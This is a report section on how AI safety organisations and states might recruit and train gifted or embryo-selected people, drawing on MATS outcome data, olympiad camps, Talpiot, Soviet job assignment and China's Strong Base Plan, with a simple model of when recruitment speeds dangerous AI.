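Safety organisations can recruit enhanced people without knowing who was selected as an embryo. They already look for teenagers and students who are exceptionally good at mathematics or programming, and that search would also reach enhanced people with those talents. Recruits usually start at a competition or camp, then encounter the arguments about AI, and go on to supervised research and a job. AI companies want many of the same people and can pay them far more.

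### Olympiads and camps

The International Mathematical Olympiad draws more than 600 school-age mathematicians each year, up to six from each country. They have passed several rounds of hard problems in their home countries, which gives recruiters good evidence of their talent. Trading firms such as Jane Street and XTX Markets have sponsored the olympiad, so safety organisations are not the only ones looking for talent there.

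The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) began in California in 2012. It is a free camp of about two weeks where mathematically gifted high school students learn about probability, game theory and common errors in reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, now known for his research on AI safety, helped found it. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) grew out of a trial camp in 2016 and takes students in their late teens. Several instructors at the camps have worked on the dangers of AI, and students can talk to them for days, though neither camp is mainly about AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both camps. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes it as the largest funder of AI safety work.

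The other students may matter as much as the instructors. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen suspects that some very clever children are drawn to AI because they have few equals to work with, and AI is something powerful that they can build alone, without asking permission. They might prefer to do science together if they had more friends of their own ability. He calls this speculative. If he is right, a camp could make reckless AI work less attractive even if nobody there mentioned AI. No study has compared the later careers of camp students with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place, so the camps' effect is unknown.

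The Atlas Fellowship spent much more on each student. In 2022 it offered about 100 high school students $50,000 each for their education, along with a free summer programme in the San Francisco Bay Area. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, funded it. Unlike students with a service bond, the fellows owed nothing in return. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, and Atlas ran again in 2023 with smaller awards before closing. It is too early to judge the first fellows' careers. Some couples pay as much to screen embryos, but Atlas gave its money to students who had already shown great ability.

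A child conceived in 2027 will reach camp age around 2044, and today's camps may have closed or lost their purpose by then. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) defends recruitment and training, which she funds at Coefficient Giving. In the comments, one reader guessed that half the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as AI systems. Another participant replied that some university students had done useful work within a year, but conceded that the objection has some merit for high school programmes.

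### Books and first exposure

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, gave Mikhail Yagudin $28,000 to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the novel, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. The book has introduced many readers to the rationalists and, through them, to the dangers of AI.

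Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why donors should buy printed copies of something anyone can read online for free. Some thought fan fiction would make a serious cause look strange, and some wanted evidence that the gift would change what the winners did. The novel also contains little about AI, so a teenager could finish it interested in ambitious technical projects without knowing why some of them are dangerous.

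Bergal asked several people in the field how they got there, and a number of them mentioned books. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Gabriel Wu received *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, as a new student at Harvard, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Ryan Kidd read Yudkowsky's novel in high school, but did not expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again around 2020. All three later met people in the field through research programmes, workshops or student groups. Bergal thinks such events can change careers even if they are only moderately good, whereas a book or video has to be exceptional.

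Her team also surveyed several hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023, 60% of them named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four most important influences on their careers. They named university groups most often (25%), followed by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (20%). But the survey mostly reached people whose recruitment had succeeded. It left out students who had read the same books and joined the same groups before choosing finance, medicine or capabilities work, so it can't show how often exposure leads to safety work. The funder was also asking about its own grants, and some respondents may have hoped for more funding.

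### MATS and the first job

Many of these routes lead to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 fellows had taken part over four years, with more than 100 mentors from AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. Fellows work for 12 weeks, either remotely or in Berkeley or London. They get a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. The stipend and computing budget total $27,000 per fellow, about the cost of all the olympiad books.

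MATS has reported several times on where its fellows went:

| Group | In safety work | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First four programmes, surveyed in 2024 | 78% | 1.4% in capabilities work |
| Spring 2024 extension, as of December 2024 | 61% full time, 22% in part | 17% without a job |
| Everyone who finished before 2025 | 80% | 10% co-founded safety start-ups |

The first row comes from a survey that only 46% of alumni answered, as MATS acknowledged. The 72 replies imply a total of about 157 alumni, and 56 of the 72 respondents were working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. The 1.4% in capabilities work was one person. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni in capabilities work, but two of them replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked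 at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two described the job as alignment as well.

The share of MATS alumni in capabilities work now looks higher. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, someone writing on behalf of MATS said its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. MATS also says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in safety. If both figures cover the same people, about 10% are in capabilities work. Part of the rise may come from better data, since people who had left the field had less reason to answer the earlier survey. Some alumni may also have changed jobs after a few years.

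Even at 10%, MATS has a far better record than the invented example earlier in this report, where only one AI researcher in ten chose safety. Selection probably explains much of the difference. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer programme and made about 120 offers. It screens applicants partly on their "theory of change" (their account of how their work would do good), and a reference from a safety organisation helps more than any other kind. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of the applicants had applied before. People who apply twice to a safety programme and have a referee in the field might well have found safety work without MATS.

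In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, fellows most often credited the programme with better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. A better test would be to compare the fellows' careers with those of the roughly 63 people on the 2026 waiting list. The people on the list nearly got an offer, so a large gap would be hard to attribute to differences in motivation before the programme.

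The selection data also suggest that a recruiter would gain little from embryo scores. Across three groups of fellows, coding test results helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. Everything in the application combined explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in those ratings. Fellows have all passed a demanding selection, which makes any test look less useful among them. But if a recent test of relevant skill doesn't predict which fellows will do well, a prediction made before birth is unlikely to do so.

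### What each side can pay

The New York Times reported that in 2025 Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left his doctoral programme, about $250 million over four years, or about $62 million a year. Bergal's team gave slightly over $150 million in 2025 to recruit and train people for work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI.

Very few people get such offers, but ordinary pay at AI companies is high too. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That year Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public employers in the field, advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000.

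The companies also employ safety researchers, so a person may be able to have both the salary and the mission. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for its 2026 safety research fellowship, three times the MATS stipend, although MATS also provides housing and meals. Safety jobs at the companies are hard to get. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, most of the fellows hoped to work at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded.

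Jobs are scarce elsewhere as well. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety worldwide, roughly 600 of them in technical research. One participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay expects much more money soon, especially from donors at Anthropic, after which good people and projects to fund would be scarce instead. The same wealth could make those people harder to hire, since colleagues who stayed in industry would be getting rich.

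Another participant suggested insuring people who leave secure careers to start recruitment or training projects. If the project failed and they couldn't find a decent job, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, and the proposer expected most people to find work within a few months. The insurance would make it less risky to enter safety work, unlike a service bond, which makes it expensive to leave. It might persuade people who mainly fear unemployment, but it wouldn't help much against an employer who offers millions.

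### The price of changing direction

Safety organisations could try to hire researchers away from capabilities work later on. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic. Myers studied the US National Institutes of Health, which mostly fund whatever scientists propose but sometimes invite applications on a topic the agency chooses. A scientist whose past work is far from that topic must decide whether the money justifies switching.

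Myers needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. As American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* explains, he compared the wording of their published abstracts with the stated aims of each invitation, using data from 2002 to 2009. The more terms they shared, the more similar he took the work to be. He then estimated an equation of this form:

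chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals

Here α is a constant, σ measures how much similarity raises the chance of applying, φ does the same for money, and δ captures the effect of competition. Leaving out the last term would make scientists appear to care less about money than they do, because a large grant attracts more applicants, which puts others off. Myers estimated the number of rivals by predicting every scientist's chance of applying and adding up the predictions.

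The ratio of σ to φ shows how much extra money would keep a scientist equally likely to apply when a topic is less similar to their work. Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so it takes 10% more money to make up for 1% less similarity. According to the draft abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

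Scientists' similarity to a topic mattered much more than money. American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. But the scientists who did move tended to stay in their new direction. Myers also found that the invited topics attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

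At the draft's price, moving 100 established scientists by one standard deviation would cost $100 million a year, two-thirds of what Bergal's team gave out in 2025. The price may be lower in AI, because an AI researcher can often switch to a safety question and keep the same tools, whereas grants from the National Institutes of Health pay for laboratories and staff. The importance of similarity is more likely to carry over to AI, and it favours recruiting people before they specialise.

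Researchers who switch to safety late may also do less valuable work. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had, a steep decline they call the "pivot penalty". Safety and capabilities research are often close enough for the penalty to be small, but this closeness also makes it easy to move in either direction, and AI companies have more money to attract researchers.

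### Who would recruit enhanced people

Benson-Tilsen expects AI companies to be good at recruiting enhanced people. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he distinguishes "Red" capabilities research, which scales up methods already known to work, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Red research needs huge computing centres and attracts investment and prestige. He thinks groups doing it may be more likely than most to single out enhanced people and recruit them effectively. A company could recruit many enhanced people together if they formed the close community he fears.

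He also worries that enhanced people could take up Blue research without being recruited, because it offers ambitious technical puzzles. A clever person can work on these with an ordinary computer, which makes Blue research hard to regulate, and he thinks it does more than Red research to bring AGI closer in the long run. Even if a safety organisation matched every company's salary, it would still have to compete with the appeal of these puzzles.

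He hopes, however, that warnings from many brilliant people would make dangerous AI harder to build, even if some of their peers joined the companies. A capabilities researcher can now dismiss critics as less clever or less informed about AI, which would be difficult if the critics were plainly at least as clever and well informed. He also thinks that understanding a distant danger makes it feel immediate. Someone who knows how HIV spreads recoils from a used needle, although the virus is invisible, and a person who understood AI well enough might react to it the same way.

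Events since 2023 support only part of this. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. The third winner, Yann LeCun, dismissed the fear, so anyone who wanted to ignore the warning could cite an equally eminent scientist. Benson-Tilsen has in mind a much larger and more united group, and no such group has yet appeared. But the company heads' example shows that people can accept that the danger is real and keep building AI, perhaps because they think their rivals would build it anyway.

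The companies could also weaken such a group by recruiting from it. Hiring a minority of enhanced people would be enough to show that the cleverest disagreed with one another. Those the companies hired would have a financial reason to stay optimistic, or at least to keep their doubts private.

Benson-Tilsen himself notes that capabilities research can use many people who are somewhat cleverer than average, while alignment mainly benefits from a few extraordinary people. His hope that brilliant critics would shame the companies also requires people who stand out from today's leading scientists. Selection today offers only a few IQ points, which would give AI companies more good candidates but create no recognisable group of exceptional people. For children selected with today's methods, the worry that AI companies will recruit them is therefore stronger than the hope that they will shame those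 companies.

### When recruitment does harm

In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one participant used invented numbers to defend MATS against the criticism that it adds researchers to capabilities work. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from ten to one to seven to one, which the participant considered much better.

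But adding capabilities researchers also brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose that it arrives after W researcher-years of capabilities work. With C capabilities researchers, that takes W/C years, so the amount of work that S safety researchers can do first is:

safety work before dangerous AI = S × W/C

The table shows what happens if a recruiter brings 1,000 people into AI who would otherwise have done something else. If W is 100,000, dangerous AI would arrive in ten years without these recruits.

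| Recruits who choose safety | Years until dangerous AI | Safety researcher-years before then |
|---|---|---|
| No one recruited | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10,100 |
| 5% | 9.1 | 9,600 |

In this model, the recruiter does net harm if fewer than one recruit in 11 chooses safety, because that is safety's existing share of the field. MATS is far above that level, but a general programme that teaches gifted teenagers machine learning might easily fall below it. The person writing for MATS was more optimistic than the model, guessing that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, though they thought ten was also plausible.

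The model overstates the benefit of recruitment if adding people can't speed up safety research. Benson-Tilsen argues that alignment researchers often have to understand one constraint before they can find the next, so extra people save less time than they would in capabilities work. If alignment took ten years however many people worked on it, an equal split between alignment and capabilities would still do harm, because it would bring the deadline forward by nearly six months. Another participant pointed out that some alignment work makes current systems more useful without helping to control much more powerful ones, so some of the work counted as safety may belong under capabilities.

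Safety recruitment programmes deserve more credit if their recruits would have gone into AI anyway, because each one who chooses safety is also one fewer person working on capabilities. Such recruits are more common now that AI is one of the most prominent careers for gifted mathematicians. This favours programmes that explain the danger of AI over those that only advertise the field.

One founder can also matter more than a thousand employees. A participant in the discussion suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk. If so, those efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that anyone who blames recruitment for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. She thinks that without it the world would face the same dangers with less understanding, and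 that so much money now flows into AI that a few more recruits can hardly speed up its development.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, expects programmes to do harm if they mostly place people where they will have reasons to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves. He expects good from programmes that place people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. Recruiters who applied this test to gifted teenagers, enhanced or not, would need to follow them for at least a decade. Camp organisers who lost touch with their students after the summer could not tell which row of the table described their work.

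## State schools, service programmes and job assignment

A government can recruit gifted people for a task without matching an AI company's salary. It can find them at school, pay for their studies and, in some countries, order them to take a job. The Soviet Union, Israel and China have run programmes of this kind. None of these programmes relied on genetic scores or involved AI safety, but they suggest what a state could achieve if it wanted enhanced people to do safety work.

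State programmes can train gifted people, which may make them more capable, and assign them to jobs, which determines how they use that ability. The Soviet Union ran training and assignment as separate policies.

### Soviet boarding schools

In August 1963 the Soviet government ordered the creation of boarding schools specialising in either physics and mathematics or chemistry and biology. According to WordDisk's *Boarding School No 45*, the decree followed a letter whose signatories included the minister for the defence industry, Academy of Sciences president Mstislav Keldysh and the physicist Isaak Kikoin. Keldysh had worked on the mathematics of rockets, and Kikoin on enriching uranium for the atomic bomb. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov helped found the Moscow school and taught there.

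The first schools opened beside leading universities in Moscow, Leningrad, Novosibirsk and Kiev. They took pupils of about 15 for their last years of school, and university professors taught some of the lessons. Many pupils came from small towns and villages where nobody could have taught them advanced mathematics. Recruiters found them through competitions and examined them in person. Big cities also had specialised day schools, and from 1970 the magazine *Kvant* brought difficult mathematics and physics to children everywhere else.

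Some pupils went on to do extraordinary work, including Yuri Matiyasevich, who attended the Moscow boarding school in its first year. In 1970, aged 22, he completed the proof that no general method can tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, settling a famous problem from 1900. Karp, who has written on the history of these schools, argues that almost any major university offers proof of their success, because its staff will almost certainly include a graduate. The Moscow school, now called AESC MSU, reports that more than 70% of its graduates go on to Moscow State University, which runs it.

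These successes do not show how much the schools added, because the schools chose some of the most able children in the country. In *The Elite Illusion* (2014), Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Joshua Angrist and Parag Pathak tested how much selective schools in Boston and New York improved exam results. Applicants who scored just above the entrance threshold had much stronger classmates than those who scored just below it, but later did about as well in exams.

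The applicants who just missed a place in Boston still had other reasonable schools to attend, whereas a village child in Siberia might have had no competent mathematics teacher. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) that International Mathematical Olympiad competitors from poorer countries went on to produce less mathematics than those from rich countries with the same score. Special schools therefore probably help most when gifted children would otherwise have few opportunities. At the present price of enhancement, few enhanced children will be in that position.

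The boarding schools did not require pupils to take particular jobs, and the state wasted some of the talent it had encouraged. In the 1970s and 1980s, examiners at Moscow State University's mathematics faculty turned away many gifted Jewish applicants by giving them unusually hard problems. Edward Frenkel, whom they failed in 1984, studied at an oil and gas institute instead. Harvard invited him to visit when he was 21, and he later became a professor at Berkeley.

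### Three years wherever the plan required

A separate rule covered university graduates, whatever school they had attended. Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job* traces it to a 1933 decree. A commission chose each graduate's first job. Graduates had to stay for at least five years, and it was illegal not to turn up. The usual term later fell to three years. In return, the employer could not dismiss the graduate during that time and might provide housing.

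Grossman (1977) explains that Soviet planners gave each region and branch of the economy a share of the scarce graduates. Graduates with little promise or "pull" had to accept the jobs they were assigned. This suggests that job assignment bound the ablest graduates least, which would make it less useful for steering exceptional people.

Some graduates refused their assignments. Isaak Rotman told the oral history archive Centropa that officials assigned him to Blagoveshchensk, on the Chinese border, when he was about to finish his studies in Leningrad. He refused to go and, after complicated efforts, got a post running a broadcasting centre near the Latvian border instead.

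Many others knew their future workplace before the commission met. Using teachers' memories and old placement papers, the Japanese researcher Horie (堀江) found that students often did practical training with the enterprise that later took them. The state limited the list of employers, and the student then settled on a job from it with a supervisor who knew them.

Belarus still assigns graduates to jobs. *They don't ask you. They assign you* (2026), a report by Moladzbel, which campaigns against the practice, says that 98,000 graduates of universities, colleges and vocational schools were assigned in 2024, for terms of one to five years. In the Brest region, 42.5% did not keep their first assigned job. Some may have had permission to leave, so this is not a rate of evasion.

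A Belarusian graduate who refuses an assignment owes compensation of six to 12 months' salary. Under the condition for staying in a bonded job, set out earlier for scholarships, a graduate who owes two years of work and would have to pay one year's salary to leave gains by taking any job that pays over 50% more. An AI company could easily offer a good researcher that much.

### After the Soviet system ended

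When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its scientists lost most of their funding but became free to leave. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran report that more than 1,000 mathematicians, nearly a tenth of the total, emigrated and that many settled in the United States. Other countries then benefited from training that the Soviet state had paid for.

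The financier George Soros funded more than 28,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union soon after its collapse, largely through grants of $500. Applicants needed a minimum number of publications, so in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) Ina Ganguli compared people just above and just below that threshold. The grants more than doubled recipients' publications and made them more likely to remain in science. They worked because $500 was a lot of money in Russia at the time and the recipients already wanted to do research.

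Western governments also paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less willing to go. Scientists who won grants may have had better prospects anyway, but the result gives some support to the idea of paying researchers to stay out of dangerous AI work.

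Parts of the old system survived without compulsion. 堀江 found that Russian students still got jobs through links between their universities and local firms. In a Russian study of attitudes to job assignment, people saw help with a first contract as a significant benefit (Petrova and Sitnikova, 2025). They also wanted flexible hours and expected to change jobs often, which would be difficult under a rule that fixed their place of work for years.

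### Talpiot

Israel's Talpiot programme trains a small number of gifted recruits for military research. It arose from the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which exposed a gap between the army's research and what soldiers needed in the field. Two Hebrew University professors proposed the programme in 1974, and it began in 1979, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stars of Israel*.

The programme selects candidates at about age 17. They study physics, mathematics, computer science or a combination of these at the Hebrew University, and spend time with military units to learn what problems soldiers have. Service consists of three years of training and six more years in the armed forces or the ministry, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Nurturing Future Generations*. A recruit who enters at 18 is therefore free to leave at about 27.

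Talpiot requires a nine-year commitment, but Israel drafts most young Jewish men for about three years anyway. For them, the programme adds roughly six years and replaces ordinary soldiering with a degree and interesting research. Teenagers in a country without conscription would give up much more to join a similar programme.

Talpiot officers match graduates to jobs with unusual care. According to Palladium's *The U.S. Can Learn From Israel’s Cognitive Meritocracy*, an essay that recommends the programme as a model, they design research jobs around the highest priorities of each branch of the military, then work on placing students throughout the degree. Recruits have years to learn about the available work while the units get to know them. This process resembles the best Soviet placements that 堀江 describes.

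The most detailed figures on later careers come from a study by Omer Doron, a Talpiot graduate, and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford University. Globes' *Study* reports the results, which cover almost 50 years of graduates:

| Outcome | Talpiot graduates |
|---|---|
| Became entrepreneurs | about 25% |
| Founded a company worth over $1 billion | about 3% |
| Professors at leading universities | about 9% |
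| Reached the rank of colonel | more than 80 people |

The study found that graduates of Stanford's business school were a fifth as likely as Talpiot graduates to found a billion-dollar company. But Talpiot picks teenagers for technical talent, and many people take a business degree to become managers or consultants, so the comparison is weak evidence of the training's effect. A few companies also have a large influence on the figure, because 3% of the first 850 graduates would be only about 25 people. Three of the four founders of Wiz, a security firm that Google bought for $32 billion, came from Talpiot. A fairer test would compare Talpiot graduates with candidates who narrowly missed a place.

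These figures don't show what share of graduates stayed in defence after their service. The 80 colonels would be 9% of the 850 graduates by 2013, and a smaller share of today's total, but others work in defence as civilians or in private firms. Benny Aminov, the general in charge of military research and development at the defence ministry's research directorate, told Globes that the directorate had not studied the programme's impact on defence. He pointed instead to the three or four Israel Defense Prizes that go each year to projects involving people from Talpiot and similar programmes.

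The other evidence on what the state gained also comes from sources with a stake in the programme. The defence ministry says that about 10% of those 850 graduates had won prestigious security awards. In ISRAEL21c's *The IDF incubator for Israel's future CEOs*, Aharon Beth-Halachmi, the programme's founder, says that almost every graduate has done something important. ISRAEL21c also mentions Elon Lindenstrauss, who in 2010 won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. His career reflects well on the programme's selection, but the programme's purpose was not pure mathematics.

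The state can count on graduates' work only during their years of service. Talpiot gets about six years of research from each graduate, and many then leave for business or universities. Its supporters reply that the companies these graduates start pay taxes and strengthen Israeli technology.

### China's special class for gifted youth

In 1978 the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in Hefei, opened a class for children who were ready for university early. The first 21 students were between 11 and 16. China had just restored university entrance examinations after the Cultural Revolution, and its leaders wanted scientists quickly.

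The best-known student was Ning Bo, who entered at 13. He wanted to study astronomy, but the university kept him in physics. He became a lecturer at 19, later publicly criticised the education of child prodigies, and became a Buddhist monk in 2003. Others had successful scientific careers, some of them outside China. Xiaowei Zhuang and the physicist Xi Yin became professors at Harvard. Zhuang helped invent a microscope that shows details smaller than the wavelength of light.

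The careers of a few famous people illustrate two problems for a state, though they cannot show how the class as a whole turned out. A state can make a gifted child study a subject without making the child want to pursue it, and those who come to love the subject may find better conditions abroad.

Later Chinese programmes took ordinary school-leavers. In 2009 the government began a plan to train top students in the basic sciences, partly in response to the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who had asked why China's universities did not produce outstanding talent. *拔尖计划15年,清华"姚班"的天才们去了哪儿?* (文学城, 2024), an article on former students of such classes, describes one who had wanted to become an astrophysicist. He chose a computer science class at Tsinghua University instead because it was the hardest to get into. He explained that many students with top marks simply choose the course that requires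 them. A prestigious state programme for safety work would also attract such students, and they might leave once something else became more prestigious.

According to the education ministry's own figures, reported by China Daily, 86% of this plan's 17,000 undergraduates went on to further study in basic disciplines, and 87% of those who completed doctorates did basic research at universities and institutes. The ministry does not say how many similar students would have done the same without the plan.

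### The Strong Base Plan

In January 2020 the ministry announced the Strong Base Plan, under which 36 leading universities would choose students who excelled in basic subjects and were willing to serve the country's strategic needs. The subjects include mathematics, physics, history and philosophy. The government's website, gov.cn, lists the fields the plan is meant to help, including computer chips, "smart technologies" and state security.

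Many strong applicants were not interested at first. Caixin's *Chinese Universities Change Tack After Tech Programs Fail to Lure Students* (2021) reports that students and parents preferred popular subjects such as finance and economics. Wuhan University fell 87 students short of its quota, and Fudan University had to hold a second round to admit another 124.

Universities now try to test applicants' motives as well as their ability. *推动强基计划提质增效 夯实基础研究人才培养根基* (程 and 于, 2026) describes Beijing Normal University's system, which uses 15 indicators to look for "aspiration, interest and talent". Aspiration includes a sense of social responsibility, attitudes to work and identification with Chinese socialism. A government could test for concern about AI in the same way, but ambitious applicants would soon learn which answers it wanted.

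Students do three years of undergraduate study, a transition year and then a master's degree or doctorate. Those who pass the reviews can enter graduate school without the national entrance examination, which millions of people take each year. This exemption is the plan's main attraction, and students who leave are penalised mainly by losing it.

Under USTC's regulations (中国科学技术大学, 2024), Strong Base students may change subject only within the plan. Students who leave the plan, whether by choice or because they fail a review, must normally continue in the ordinary course in the same discipline. They also lose the right to enter graduate school without the examination and the right to rejoin the plan. Fudan's mathematics school (复旦大学数学科学学院) takes away the same two rights under its *复旦大学数学学科强基计划进退、阶段性考核及转段学业考核办法* (2023).

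The USTC rules do not require graduates to take a particular job. The plan is meant to keep people in useful subjects until they have a research degree, on the assumption that most will then choose related work. This is much milder than Soviet job assignment, but it affects students at an age when many are still finding out what they like.

The first students reached the point of moving on to graduate study in 2023 and 2024. *2020年入学的“强基一代”都去哪了* (徐, 2024), written for a newspaper in Shandong province, collects results from several universities. The newest figures come from the physics school of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, which reviewed the students who entered in 2024 (中山大学物理学院, 2026).

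| Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shandong University, all subjects | Went on to graduate study in the plan | 168 of 180 (93%) |
| Nankai University, physics | Went on to graduate study in the plan | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Nankai University, physics | Stayed in the physics school | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Shandong University, history | Stayed in history or archaeology | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Sun Yat-sen University, physics | Passed the 2026 review | 10 of 15 (67%) |

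The high rates at the top of the table partly reflect how universities manage the groups. Shandong offered 180 places in 2020 but admitted only 72 people through the plan. It filled the rest from students who had already arrived, so up to 60% of the group had tried university life before committing. 徐 also found that many universities replace students who leave, so the 20 or 30 people who go on to graduate study may not be the same ones who started.

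The Sun Yat-sen review moved five of the 15 students into the ordinary physics course and admitted three others to the plan. A headcount afterwards would give 13 out of 15, or 87%, although only 10 of the original 15, or 67%, had stayed. The five had the lowest marks, so the review doesn't show whether they had lost interest. 复旦大学's *首届强基毕业生转段申请通过率达100%* (2024) reports that every application for graduate study from Fudan's first group succeeded, but students who had already left did not apply.

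Even an accurate rate would overstate students' commitment. A student who now dislikes physics may stay because leaving means moving to an ordinary physics course and sitting a competitive examination. But a student may also come to like a subject after being kept in it. One Nankai student told 徐 that he had planned to move to a field such as AI after three years, but came to like physics and stayed to do a doctorate in optics.

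China is expanding the plan before anyone can judge what its graduates achieve. 光明日报's *从2026年高考招录，看人才自主培养新图景* (2026) cites media reports that the yearly intake would grow from about 10,000 to 18,000 at 39 universities. 吕's *学校召开强基计划人才培养工作联席会* (2026) reports that managers at China Agricultural University discussed the larger and more varied intake in October and wanted to make it easier for students to move in and out of the plan.

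### The programmes compared

| Programme | Age at selection | Who set the mission | Length of obligation | Share who stayed | What the state got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet boarding schools | About 15 | Scientists and defence officials | None | No career figure; over 70% at the Moscow school now go on to its university | Mathematicians and scientists, some of whom later emigrated |
| Soviet job assignment | Early twenties | Economic planners | Five years, later about three | No Soviet figure; 57.5% kept their first job in one region of Belarus | Staff for posts that were hard to fill |
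| Talpiot | About 17 | Defence ministry | Nine years, including the degree | Unknown after service | Six years of research per graduate, and later new companies |
| USTC gifted class | 11 to 16 in the first class | University and national leaders | No separate work duty known | Unknown | Scientists, some of them working abroad |
| Strong Base Plan | About 18 | Education ministry | No work duty in USTC's rules | 67% to 100%, depending on the measure | Graduate students; too early to judge their research |

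Talpiot requires six years of service, the longest obligation in the table, and also takes the most care in placing people. Without good research posts, those six years might produce little more than Soviet job assignment did in a remote town. Talpiot also selects its recruits so strictly that nobody can tell how much the obligation itself achieves.

Training people well may make them harder to assign to jobs. Better-educated people get more job offers, at home and abroad, so the state has to offer them more or restrict them more to keep them. The Soviet Union could stop its mathematicians from emigrating, and many left when it no longer did so.

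### Applying this to safety work

A programme the size of Talpiot could make a substantial difference to AI safety because the field is small. Talpiot produced 850 graduates in its first 34 years, or about 25 a year. If graduates of a similar programme each worked on safety for six years, about 150 would be doing so at any time, equal to nearly 14% of McAleese's 2025 estimate of about 1,100 people in the field.

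Talpiot's officers can ask an air force which problems it most needs to solve, and the air force will employ the person who solves them. AI safety has no such agreed employer. A government could create jobs at its own institute, but much of the important work takes place inside companies that officials do not control. The government would also have to decide which problems count, as a panel certifying jobs for a scholarship would.

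A state could train people for safety work whose results are easy to recognise, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft or detecting secret training runs in data centres. Officials can check much of this work, for example by hiding a training run and seeing whether the inspectors find it. A service programme would suit these jobs quite well, and the work might give researchers more time to solve alignment.

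Alignment research is harder to check than aircraft design. In an extreme case of compelled work, the Soviet Union under Stalin imprisoned many of its best engineers and made them work in prison laboratories. Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, as a prisoner. His case suggests that people can do original work under compulsion, but officials could see whether the aeroplane flew. No comparable test can show that an alignment method will control a system more capable than any that exists. A researcher who only wanted to finish the required years of service could submit something plausible, and officials might believe it.

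The programmes also take a long time. A child conceived in 2027 would reach Talpiot's selection age around 2045 and finish nine years of study and service around 2054. A programme's AI safety mission would have to survive several changes of government in that time. Military research can survive them because every government wants to defend the country, but support for AI safety could vary with each election or new AI product.

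### If the state chooses capabilities work

A state that could direct enhanced people into safety work could also direct them into capabilities work. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that regimes that coerce people into intelligence enhancement might also coerce them into AGI research. He adds that if other countries disapproved of enhancement, the regimes that allowed it might be the same ones that ignored rules on AI. He also suggests that a government might hurry to build AGI first if it saw a rival enhancing its children and refusing to share the method.

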